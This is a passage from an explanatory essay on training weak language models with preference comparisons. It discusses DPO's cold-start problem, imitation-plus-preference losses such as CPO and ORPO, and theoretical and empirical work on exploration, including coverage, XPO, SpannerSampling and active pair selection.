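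This is only one example, but it fits the idea that demonstrations teach the model how to write a solution and comparisons then make its solutions more accurate. That would be hard to explain if the base model had no relevant skill, since 1,000 solutions are very few to learn arithmetic and how to read word problems from. Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, also solved more than half of GSM8K after KTO without SFT.

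Still, learning the layout itself makes the model better at mathematics, because the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step, instead of answering in one phrase and having to do all the work before producing the first digit. The demonstrations were also correct solutions to problems from the GSM8K training set, so they could have taught some mathematics. Training on demonstrations with the right layout but wrong arithmetic would help to separate the two effects.

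Lack of skill may explain more of the failure at 1B and 3B, where DPO hardly helped even with summaries. But format could matter there too, because the researchers put every task into a chat template, which uses fixed markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Base models have had little training on such templates. The even smaller GPT-2 that learned to summarise without demonstrations had a more familiar prompt, "TL;DR:", although it also had the advantage of training on its own summaries.

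The researchers suggest that DPO tends to penalise step-by-step answers because they are far from what the base model normally writes. If so, a smaller β should help, because it lets the policy move further from the base model. Lowering β from 0.1 did improve performance in mathematics, but only slightly. A smaller β does not change the direction in which the preference pairs push the policy, and these pairs gave it little push towards the step-by-step layout.

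A small base model can get past a cold start in mathematics if it sometimes answers correctly and its training rewards those answers, as Bansal and colleagues' 1B checkpoints did with automatic checks. DPO failed at the same size, but that failure reflects the use of fixed pairs from another model as much as it reflects the base model.

### A 7B model that could not stop

Two years earlier, *ZEPHYR* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) had reported results that became standard evidence for putting SFT first. Zephyr is a chat model that the AI company Hugging Face trained from the base version of Mistral 7B without using any human judgements. Its demonstrations were about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which contains four model responses to each of 64,000 prompts, with ratings by GPT-4. In each pair, the top-rated response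 was the winner and a random one of the other three was the loser.

The researchers compared four ways of training the same base model. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores the model's answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
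| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the winning responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Tunstall and colleagues conclude that without SFT, models "are not able to learn at all from feedback". The table does not support so strong a claim, because it has no score for the base model before SFT or DPO. DPO alone might have improved the model a good deal and still left it far behind the models trained with SFT. SFT also used many more examples than DPO in this comparison.

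Their sample conversation suggests what went wrong. When asked what position a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place, the model trained only with DPO answered correctly, in almost the same words as the model trained with both methods. But instead of stopping, it printed the chat template's markers over and over, and it did the same after answering the follow-up question. A judge would mark this down heavily, although the model's knowledge was not at fault. The researchers describe the problem as a struggle to learn the chat template.

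The DPO loss makes this kind of failure easy to understand. Both responses in a pair normally end properly, so comparing them provides almost no information about stopping, whereas each demonstration includes an example of where to stop.

### A test with human judgements

In *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), Thakkar and colleagues compared DPO with SFT on two 7B base models, LLaMA-1 and Mistral, and on an instruction-tuned relative of each. The data came from Anthropic's human comparisons and from BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and safety. SFT trained the models to imitate the preferred response in each pair and DPO used both responses, so the two methods drew on the same data, unlike in the Zephyr comparison. Each run lasted 700 steps with 16 examples per step.

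These are the AlpacaEval win rates after training on the BeaverTails helpfulness data. They are low because the opponent was GPT-4.

| Starting model | After SFT | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-1, base | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Vicuna, instruction-tuned from LLaMA-1 | 8.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral, base | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 8.1% | 15.3% |

SFT worked better than DPO for both base models but worse for both instruction-tuned ones. The LLaMA-1 result varied by dataset, however. With Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, the base model won 2.2% of the time after DPO and only 0.4% after SFT.

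DPO also did better on toxicity. The researchers gave the models prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and scored the continuations with a classifier. LLaMA-1 produced less toxic text after DPO than after SFT in five of six comparisons. A model may learn more easily from rejected examples to avoid toxic language than to answer questions well, since avoiding toxic language only requires it to do less of something it already does.

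The Mistral base model was less stable. After DPO on the BeaverTails helpfulness data, its toxicity score (higher is better) fell from 1.3 to −9.4, while SFT raised it to 1.6. After DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, it correctly answered only 15% of a set of difficult reasoning questions, compared with 40% after SFT. A gap that large looks more like a breakdown in the model's output than a loss of knowledge.

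The researchers propose that a weak base model gives DPO a poor implied reward. This can't be true at the start of training, when the implied reward is zero for every response regardless of the model. But a weak model might be unable to learn a good implied reward if its internal representation does not separate good answers from bad ones. The results are consistent with this explanation, but also with likelihood displacement.

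### When the test supplies the format

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, trained the same Mistral base model as Zephyr on almost the same data, with and without SFT first. They tried DPO, KTO, CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) and IPO (identity preference optimisation). IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the winner's and loser's log ratios, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

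In conversation, the results for DPO agreed with Zephyr's, but those for some other methods did not. On GSM8K, most methods did better without SFT. The model trained with SFT alone solved 26.8% of the problems.

| Method | GSM8K with SFT first | GSM8K without SFT | MT-Bench without SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 30.6% | 36.0% | Below the SFT model |
| IPO | 31.3% | 19.9% | Below the SFT model |
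| CPO | 27.9% | 34.2% | Similar to the SFT model |
| KTO | 34.7% | 42.2% | Similar to the SFT model |

DPO without SFT also outscored SFT followed by DPO on MMLU (63.1% to 59.9%) and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (51.2% to 44.8%).

Nearly the same recipe therefore performs badly in chat and well on benchmarks, most likely, I think, because of how the benchmarks work. In this study the GSM8K prompt contained five worked examples, which show the model how to lay out a solution. MMLU and TruthfulQA compare the probabilities the model assigns to given options, so it doesn't have to write an answer. MT-Bench provides neither worked examples nor answer options. Raghavendra and colleagues, who found a severe cold-start problem in mathematics, tested their models without worked examples.

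This is the best evidence that DPO's cold-start problem is largely one of format, at least for 7B models. However, Saeidi and colleagues do not list the untrained base model's scores, so SFT may have lowered the model's accuracy instead of DPO raising it. Either way, the model could solve problems without training on demonstrations once the prompt showed it how to answer.

### Imitation and preference in one loss

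CPO's success without SFT is less surprising once one looks at its loss for a pair:

−log σ( β log π(y_w | x) − β log π(y_l | x) ) − log π(y_w | x)

The first part of CPO's loss resembles DPO without the reference model, and the second is the ordinary SFT loss on the winning response. Using CPO on a base model skips the separate SFT stage but still trains the model to imitate every winner in the dataset. CPO's results therefore don't show that comparisons can replace demonstrations. KTO has no SFT term, so its result is stronger evidence that some methods can work without imitation.

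In the three-response example, DPO's loss stays the same as long as the ratio between the two notes does. The added imitation term, however, falls from 6.9 (−log 0.001) to 2.7 (−log 0.07) when the warm note's probability rises from 0.1% to 7%. With the ratio fixed, training can reduce the total loss only by making the warm note more likely, which takes probability away from the worksheet.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines the two aims in a slightly different way:

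−log P(y_w | x) − λ · log σ( log[ odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x) ] )

P is the geometric mean of the probabilities of a response's tokens, so a response doesn't get a low value merely for being long. The odds are P / (1 − P), and λ sets the weight of the preference part of the loss. Suppose P is 0.5 for the winner and 0.4 for the loser. Their odds are then 1 and 0.67, a ratio of 1.5. The imitation part of the loss is 0.69, and the preference part is 0.51 before weighting. With λ = 0.1, the total is 0.74, most of it from imitation.

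ORPO adds a preference term to the imitation loss because training only on good notes also makes bad notes more likely. Good and bad notes share a layout and much of their wording. The combined loss raises the probability of notes in general while making good notes more likely relative to bad ones. ORPO uses no reference model, so no term in the loss keeps the policy near its weak starting point.

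CPO and ORPO are convenient for a weak base model, but they only work if the preferred responses are good enough to serve as demonstrations. If the pairs come from the weak model itself, it would be trained to copy the less bad of two poor responses.

### Preference pairs as preparation

More recent work has turned the usual order around and used preference pairs to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, in place of SFT. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *METIS-SPECS*, argue that SFT on worked solutions teaches the format of an answer and the solution to particular problems at the same time. The model then becomes too attached to the training examples, which limits what it can discover later. They propose to teach the format alone, in four steps:

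1. Train the starting model briefly with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and the required format.
2. Sample solutions from this improved model and from the original. Build pairs in which both answers are correct, but only the winner separates its reasoning from its final answer in the required way. If a loser happens to have the right format, corrupt it, for example by deleting the markers around the answer.
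3. Return to the original model and train it on about 9,000 of these pairs.
4. Train the result with GRPO.

The starting model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes both images and text. The table gives the average score for each preparation on five benchmarks of visual and mathematical reasoning after the final step.

| Preparation before the final GRPO stage | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| SFT | 47.7 |
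| Preference pairs with winners from a 32B model | 46.4 |
| Preference pairs with winners from a 72B model | 49.0 |
| Preference pairs with winners from the original 7B model | 48.8 |
| Preference pairs with winners from the GRPO-trained 7B model | 50.0 |

The untrained model averaged 43.3. The reported scores for the model after step 1 average 47.9, so for this model, reinforcement learning with no preparation did about as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Pairs that differed only in format also prepared the model better (50.0) than pairs that mixed format with correctness (48.7). The teacher's size mattered less than its similarity to the student, which fits the evidence that DPO works best when the model already assigns the responses a reasonable probability.

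Two details make this much weaker evidence against demonstrations for base models. First, Chen and colleagues added the SFT loss on the winning response to the DPO loss, with equal weight, so the preparation was not pure preference training. In their tests of generalisation, SFT learned fastest when the test used the training format, DPO did better when the format changed, and the combination did best overall. Second, they label the starting model "Instruct" in their tables, so it was not a base model in the sense used here. It had no cold start to overcome, because before any of this training it already produced the required format 42% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time on the training questions.

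The same caution applies even more strongly to the largest models. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters adapted two open models for legal, tax and news work while trying to preserve their other abilities. The larger starting model, Qwen3.5-397B, was an instruction-tuned reasoning model that already scored 94.9% on the mathematics tests, and the training raised its average across all benchmarks from 73.0 to 78.5. More SFT can easily harm such a model, because it has abilities to lose and little left to learn about answering questions. The risk is smaller for a base model that continues instructions as though they were worksheets, because it has less to lose and still has to learn to answer questions.

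### How few demonstrations might be enough

These results suggest a cheap check to run before paying for demonstrations. The developer can put a few worked examples in the base model's prompt and see how often it succeeds. If it does well, it mainly needs to learn the format, and a few hundred demonstrations or an imitation term in the loss may be enough preparation for training on comparisons. If it still fails almost every time, learning the format won't help much, and the model probably needs more training data on the subject.

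Some tasks may need no demonstrations. GPT-2 needed none to write more cheerful stories, because base models already continue stories, and context distillation can supply a format for conversation. In the hardest Atari games, however, demonstrations had to supply the behaviour itself, and presenting the game differently would not have helped.

Training on more demonstrations than necessary may also lower a model's scores. In the experiments with Mistral, models that had first trained on 200,000 conversations usually scored lower on benchmarks than models that had not, and Bansal and colleagues found that SFT on mathematics lowered scores on unrelated tests. The 1,000 demonstrations that Raghavendra and colleagues used cost far less and were enough for DPO to work on an 8B model. It is less certain that so few would be enough for a 1B model, which may be missing more than the format.

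## Searching deliberately for better responses

Demonstrations and borrowed pairs both need a person or a model that can already do the task. Without one, a developer has to find good responses among those the weak model can produce. Drawing more samples helps, and so does choosing carefully which ones to compare.

Exploration is passive when training draws two responses from the current model and a judge picks the better one. Online DPO does this repeatedly, with fresh pairs from the latest model. Exploration is active when responses are chosen because comparing them would be informative. Suppose the worksheet-writing model produces sixteen responses to a request for a thank-you note: fourteen worksheets, a shopping list and a short letter. If a developer picks two at random, there is a 76% chance that both are worksheets. An active method would pair the letter with a worksheet, because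 no earlier judgement shows which kind people prefer. Christiano and colleagues did something similar with robots and games, showing people the pairs on which the predictions of several reward models differed. A developer can also train the model to write responses unlike those already judged.

### The coverage coefficient

How much a weak model needs active exploration depends on its coverage, which theorists measure with a coefficient:

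C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over all prompts x and responses y

Here π* is the best policy under the KL-penalised objective and π_ref is the starting model. A large C indicates poor coverage, meaning that π* often writes something that π_ref rarely writes.

For example, suppose there is one prompt, β is 0.1, and every real note earns 1 more point of reward than any other response. The formula for the optimal policy then gives these values:

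| Starting probability of a note | Probability under the ideal policy | C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | about 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | about 6,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% | about 21,600 |

In the first two rows, C is close to the number of samples it takes to see a note. In the last row, C is much smaller than that number because the KL penalty is strong enough that even the ideal policy seldom writes notes. C cannot exceed e^(R/β), where R is the range of possible rewards, which is about 22,000 in this example. If β falls to 0.05, the ideal policy in the last row writes a note 99.8% of the time, and C rises to about 998,000. A developer who lowers β to let the model change more therefore gets worse coverage from the same starting model.

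### What passive exploration can cost

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that online DPO can need an enormous number of comparisons even when there are only two possible responses. For any sufficiently small β, they construct a starting model that rarely gives the better response. With a constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces then stays at least 1/8 of a point below the best achievable value of the objective until the number of comparisons exceeds

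½ · e^(1/(8β))

This is about 260 comparisons when β is 0.02 and about 134,000 when β is 0.01. The proof relies on the chance that the better response never appears in a pair. Ordinary DPO on a fixed set of the starting model's responses has the same problem.

### A bonus for moving away from old responses

Xie and colleagues propose an algorithm called XPO, which adds one term to the loss of online DPO. Each round has three steps:

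1. For a new prompt, sample one response from the current policy and one from the starting model.
2. Ask the judge which is better and add the pair to the dataset.
3. Find the policy that minimises the DPO loss on all the pairs so far, plus α · Σ log π(ỹ), where the sum runs over the responses that came from the starting model and α sets the strength of the bonus.

The extra term falls when the policy makes the starting model's responses less likely. Suppose the model writes a worksheet 90% of the time, a shopping list 9.9% of the time and a note 0.1% of the time, and that judges have so far compared only worksheets with lists. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of worksheets and lists, so training can halve both without changing it. Halving them lowers the extra term and raises the note's probability to about 50%. The next pair may well include a note and a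 worksheet. The DPO loss will then keep the note's probability high if judges prefer the note and lower it if they don't.

This is a form of "optimism in the face of uncertainty", a standard principle in reinforcement learning. The learner acts as though each untested option is as good as the evidence allows. Trying an option then either earns a high reward or shows that it is worse than assumed.

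XPO samples one response in each pair from the starting model because sampling both from the current policy can stop exploration when β is small, even if the starting model covers good responses well. For example, an unlucky early judgement could make a good response too rare to appear again.

The number of comparisons in XPO's guarantee is proportional to the coverability of the whole family of policies that training can choose from, and doesn't depend on C. Coverability is the smallest number K for which a single distribution gives every response at least 1/K of the probability that any policy in the family gives it. With two possible responses, giving each a probability of 1/2 achieves K = 2, however biased the starting model is. XPO therefore doesn't need exponentially many comparisons in the two-response example.

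The guarantee is much less reassuring for text. If the family contained every possible policy over 20-token strings from a 30,000-token vocabulary, K would equal the number of strings, about 3.5 × 10^89. K is smaller only if the policies are related, so that learning about one response also gives information about others. In the example with three responses, the note was the only untested option. A language model has a vast number of untested options, most of them gibberish, and the bonus doesn't distinguish gibberish from responses like the note. The model has to generalise well enough to rule out most gibberish after a few comparisons.

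### When one response nearly always wins

The number of comparisons in XPO's guarantee has another exponential factor, e^(4R), where R is the range of the rewards. This factor is about 55 when rewards span 1 point and about 485 million when they span 5. Xie and colleagues attribute it to the Bradley-Terry model and note that all earlier guarantees of this kind also depend exponentially on R.

When one response is far better than another, choices between them give little information about the size of the gap. If a note scores 5 points above a worksheet, it loses about one comparison in 150. If it scores 10 points above, it loses about one in 22,000. A few hundred judgements can't reliably distinguish a 5-point lead from a 10-point lead. This particularly affects weak models, because a good note may score far above everything they usually write.

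SE-POPO, a 2025 algorithm, reduces the dependence on the reward range from exponential to polynomial. It explores based on how often a response would win, and it periodically replaces the source of opposing responses with its own latest policy. A new note that would beat every worksheet might beat the previous round's notes only 73% of the time, so judgements still provide information about its quality.

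Proofs about numbers of comparisons don't show whether XPO works on a real language model. Another version of the paper, *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), reports a test using feedback from a preference model. XPO did better on chat benchmarks than iterative DPO, a version of online DPO with larger batches. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT, had already learned from demonstrations, so the trial didn't test XPO on a base model.

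### Saving labels without saving computation

The discussion so far covers only the number of comparisons an algorithm needs. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) also counted how many responses it has to sample. They concluded that starting from a model with poor coverage requires a lot of computation, but not necessarily many comparisons.

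In their framework, an algorithm can find responses only by sampling from a model, and can then request scores for some of them. The scores could come from a person or an automatic check. Their main analysis uses numerical rewards, but they say their main algorithms extend readily to comparisons.

They prove that, when rewards span 1 point and the responses vary in enough ways, any algorithm in this framework must in the worst case either draw a number of samples roughly proportional to the smaller of C and e^(1/(2β)), or request scores for at least an eighth of all possible responses. The second option is infeasible for text.

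In the proof, an algorithm has to find one high-reward response that the starting model almost never produces. It can draw about C samples until the response turns up, or it can look for parameter settings that make the response common. The number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters. No bonus or way of choosing pairs lets the algorithm avoid both the sampling and the parameter search.

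Active exploration can therefore help a moderately weak model. If notes start at 1 in 10,000 and C is 6,900, a computer can easily generate several times that many responses, and people would have to judge only a few. But if a behaviour is so rare that sampling would never produce it, active exploration can't help either.

### How SpannerSampling chooses what to label

Using fewer labels requires identifying which of thousands of samples are worth labeling. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, represents each response as a list of d numbers, called features. The difference between two responses' features shows what could be learned from comparing them. The algorithm has two phases.

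1. **Collect varied pairs.** For each prompt, sample many pairs from the starting model and measure how new each pair's difference is compared with those already labelled. When a pair is new enough, request scores for both responses, store the pair and go to the next prompt. The stored pairs form the "spanner".
2. **Estimate the reward.** Fit a reward model to all the labelled pairs, with reward as a weighted sum of the features.
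3. **Sample promising responses.** For a new prompt, draw one response from the starting model. Draw the other from a version of the starting model that favours responses with a high estimated reward, treating the estimated advantage as zero where the spanner provides too little information. Request scores for both and return to step 2.

Step 1 is the first phase, and steps 2 and 3 repeat throughout the second. The measure of novelty for a difference v is

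√( vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v )

where Σ starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix and gains a term v vᵀ for each labelled pair.

Suppose there are two features, Σ starts as the identity matrix, and the algorithm labels any pair with novelty above 0.5. The first pair of worksheets that differ by one unit in the first feature has a novelty of 1, so the algorithm labels it. The next pair like this has a novelty of 0.71, and the one after it 0.58. After these three pairs, the novelty falls to 0.5 and the algorithm stops labelling them. It can then sample thousands more without using a judge. The first pair that differs by one unit in the second feature, perhaps because one worksheet contains a note, still has a novelty of 1 and receives a label.

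The number of labels therefore doesn't depend on C. For a final error of ε, ignoring constants and logarithms, it is proportional to

R² · d² / ( β · min(ε, β) )

This is small only compared with an exponential. If d were 4,096, the length of the hidden embedding in Llama 3 8B, d² alone would be about 17 million. The formula is a worst-case upper bound, and real tasks may need far fewer labels, but it gives no reason to expect a few thousand to be enough.

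SpannerSampling also leaves the starting model's parameters unchanged. It improves the output by generating many candidates for each reply and accepting one with a probability that depends on its estimated reward. A single reply can take about C samples, or several thousand in the example with 1-in-10,000 notes. A developer could then train the model to imitate the accepted replies, which would reduce the computation needed for each reply, but the guarantee doesn't cover that step.

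### Why changing the loss may not be enough

XPO needs few labels in theory, but it also has to find the policy that minimises its loss. The bonus makes this harder by changing the loss so that gradient descent can get stuck. Xie and colleagues expected the difficulty to increase as β gets smaller.

Foster and colleagues prove that this fault extends to every method that labels only samples from the family of policies it is training. This includes online DPO, XPO and any method that gets its exploratory policies by minimising a loss. No such method can be guaranteed to keep both the number of labels and the running time low, unless a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems is false.

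The proof uses a case in which nearly every policy in the family gives the same useless response almost all the time. A policy gives informative responses only if its parameters encode a good solution to a hard logic puzzle, so finding a useful policy is as hard as solving the puzzle. SpannerSampling avoids the puzzle by drawing many samples from the starting model and filtering them, so it doesn't need a policy in the family that produces the informative responses.

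This is a worst-case result, and ordinary language tasks may never resemble the puzzle, so an exploration bonus could still work well in practice. But the proof suggests that a developer with spare computing power should consider using some of it to generate and filter candidates, not only for a more elaborate loss.

### Exploring one step at a time

Coverage can be poor for a whole response but good for each of its tokens. If the base model assigns 90% probability to each correct token of a 100-token answer, and the ideal policy always gives that answer, C is about 38,000, but the largest ratio for any single token is only 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

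Foster and colleagues describe a second algorithm whose computation depends on the token-level ratio. It first learns how to choose the last token, then works backwards through the response, and it can restart from any partial response it has already reached. This could greatly reduce the computation needed to find the 100-token answer. It wouldn't help with a note that begins with "Dear" if the model starts that way only once in 38,000 attempts, because the token-level ratio is then also 38,000. The algorithm's guarantee depends much more heavily on other quantities, such as the length of the response, and Foster and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

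### What fixed features leave out

Both algorithms rely on a simplified description of a language model, called the linear softmax. In its basic form, every policy that training can reach looks like this:

π_θ(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp( ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β )

φ(x, y) is the list of features, θ is a list of weights that training adjusts, and the angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The features never change. This is roughly like freezing a whole network except for its last layer. Foster and colleagues also assume that some setting of θ gives the ideal policy.

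The assumption may be reasonable for a strong model. The researchers cite some evidence that fine-tuning often changes a pretrained network only slightly, so its features stay nearly fixed. But a model trained on too little text may not have suitable features. If its features are the same for a correct proof and a plausible wrong one, no θ can raise the probability of one relative to the other. The novelty measure also couldn't distinguish them, so the algorithm would have no basis for choosing the correct proof to label.

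Training a real network can create new features, which might remove this obstacle, but the guarantees don't cover that case. Foster and colleagues consider extending their algorithms to nonlinear policies perhaps the most important question they leave open. Their lower bound on computation is relevant beyond linear models, so the warning about poor coverage is better supported than the remedy.

### Coverage can improve without a bonus

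Once passive training has found some good responses, it does better than the two-response example suggests. This is because, as Kim and colleagues showed, each sufficiently large on-policy batch improves the coverage of the next. If notes start at 1 in 10,000 responses, a first batch of 50,000 pairs would contain about ten. If training on that batch raised the rate to 1 in 100, a second batch of only 1,000 pairs would contain about twenty. Kim and colleagues suggest that training may benefit from large batches early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the policy needs precise adjustments.

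They also propose replacing half of each batch with responses from a fixed distribution designed to cover all the features evenly. In their linear model, this removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds of training. But designing the distribution requires considering every possible response to every prompt, which isn't practical for text. They didn't test this method in their experiments.

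Kim and colleagues tested ordinary on-policy DPO on Reddit summaries, starting from a Pythia model of about a billion parameters. A 6.9B reward model chose the better summary in each pair. On-policy training kept improving over five rounds, while DPO on only the first round's pairs levelled off early and got worse after its first pass through them. On-policy training had an advantage in this comparison because each round added newly labelled pairs. The starting model was small, but it had already gone through SFT on summaries, so it wasn't weak at the task.

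A second experiment began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. Another reward model supplied the preferences. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 32.0% |
| Off-policy DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

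The steady improvement fits the theory, but a model that already wins a third of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo can easily produce good answers. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how large the first batch would have to be for a weak model.

### A tenfold saving in simulated choices

The largest measured saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with a version of Google's 9B Gemma model that had gone through SFT. They simulated people's choices with a much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They had 200,000 training prompts, covering writing, coding, mathematics and other tasks.

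Their exploration method works as follows:

1. For each prompt, sample sixteen responses from the current policy.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs, have 100 small networks on top of the reward model predict how likely the judge is to prefer the first response.
3. Show the judge the pair on which the predictions vary most.
4. After every 64 choices, update the reward model and the policy.

The variance between the networks' predictions helps distinguish pairs of responses that are about equally good from pairs the networks haven't yet learned to compare. If all the networks predict 50%, the variance is zero, and another judgement would improve them little. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and the judge's answer will show which half is closer. In one of the researchers' examples, the prompt asks whether a statement about drinking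 water is positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The offline baseline's pairs all came from the starting model. The researchers measured win rates against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts, using the same simulated judge that had provided the training choices. This shows that the method learned that judge's preferences efficiently, but people might not agree with the judge.

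The tenfold saving combines the benefits of exploration and frequent updates. The researchers also ran an online version that picked two of the sixteen responses at random, and it too did much better than the offline baseline. Exploration improved on it further, but the tenfold figure doesn't isolate its contribution. By extending fitted curves well beyond the data, the paper also projects that a million choices would be as useful as a billion offline ones.

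The online versions needed one more change. Training usually collapsed after a number of batches unless the researchers lowered the learning rate or went back to an earlier checkpoint. They solved this with an "affirmative nudge", a small positive number added to the signal for every response. Apart from the penalty for moving too fast, a pair would otherwise raise one response as much as it lowers the other. The nudge makes the better response rise a little more than the worse one falls, and if the two are equally good, both rise. This seems safe when the model's typical answers are decent, but in a weak model it would also slightly reinforce pairs of worksheets.

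Sampling sixteen responses per prompt makes rare behaviour easier to find. Over 20,000 prompts, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear about 32 times among the candidates, compared with about 4 if the model wrote only two responses per prompt. If the reward networks disagreed about the behaviour, most of those 32 could reach the judge.

However, Asghari and colleagues sampled candidates from only the five most likely tokens at each step. For a Gemma model that already follows instructions, most of the continuations this removes are bad, and enough variety remains to compare. But "Dear" might not be among the worksheet-writing model's five most likely first tokens. In that case, none of the sixteen candidates could start with "Dear", however many prompts the developer used.
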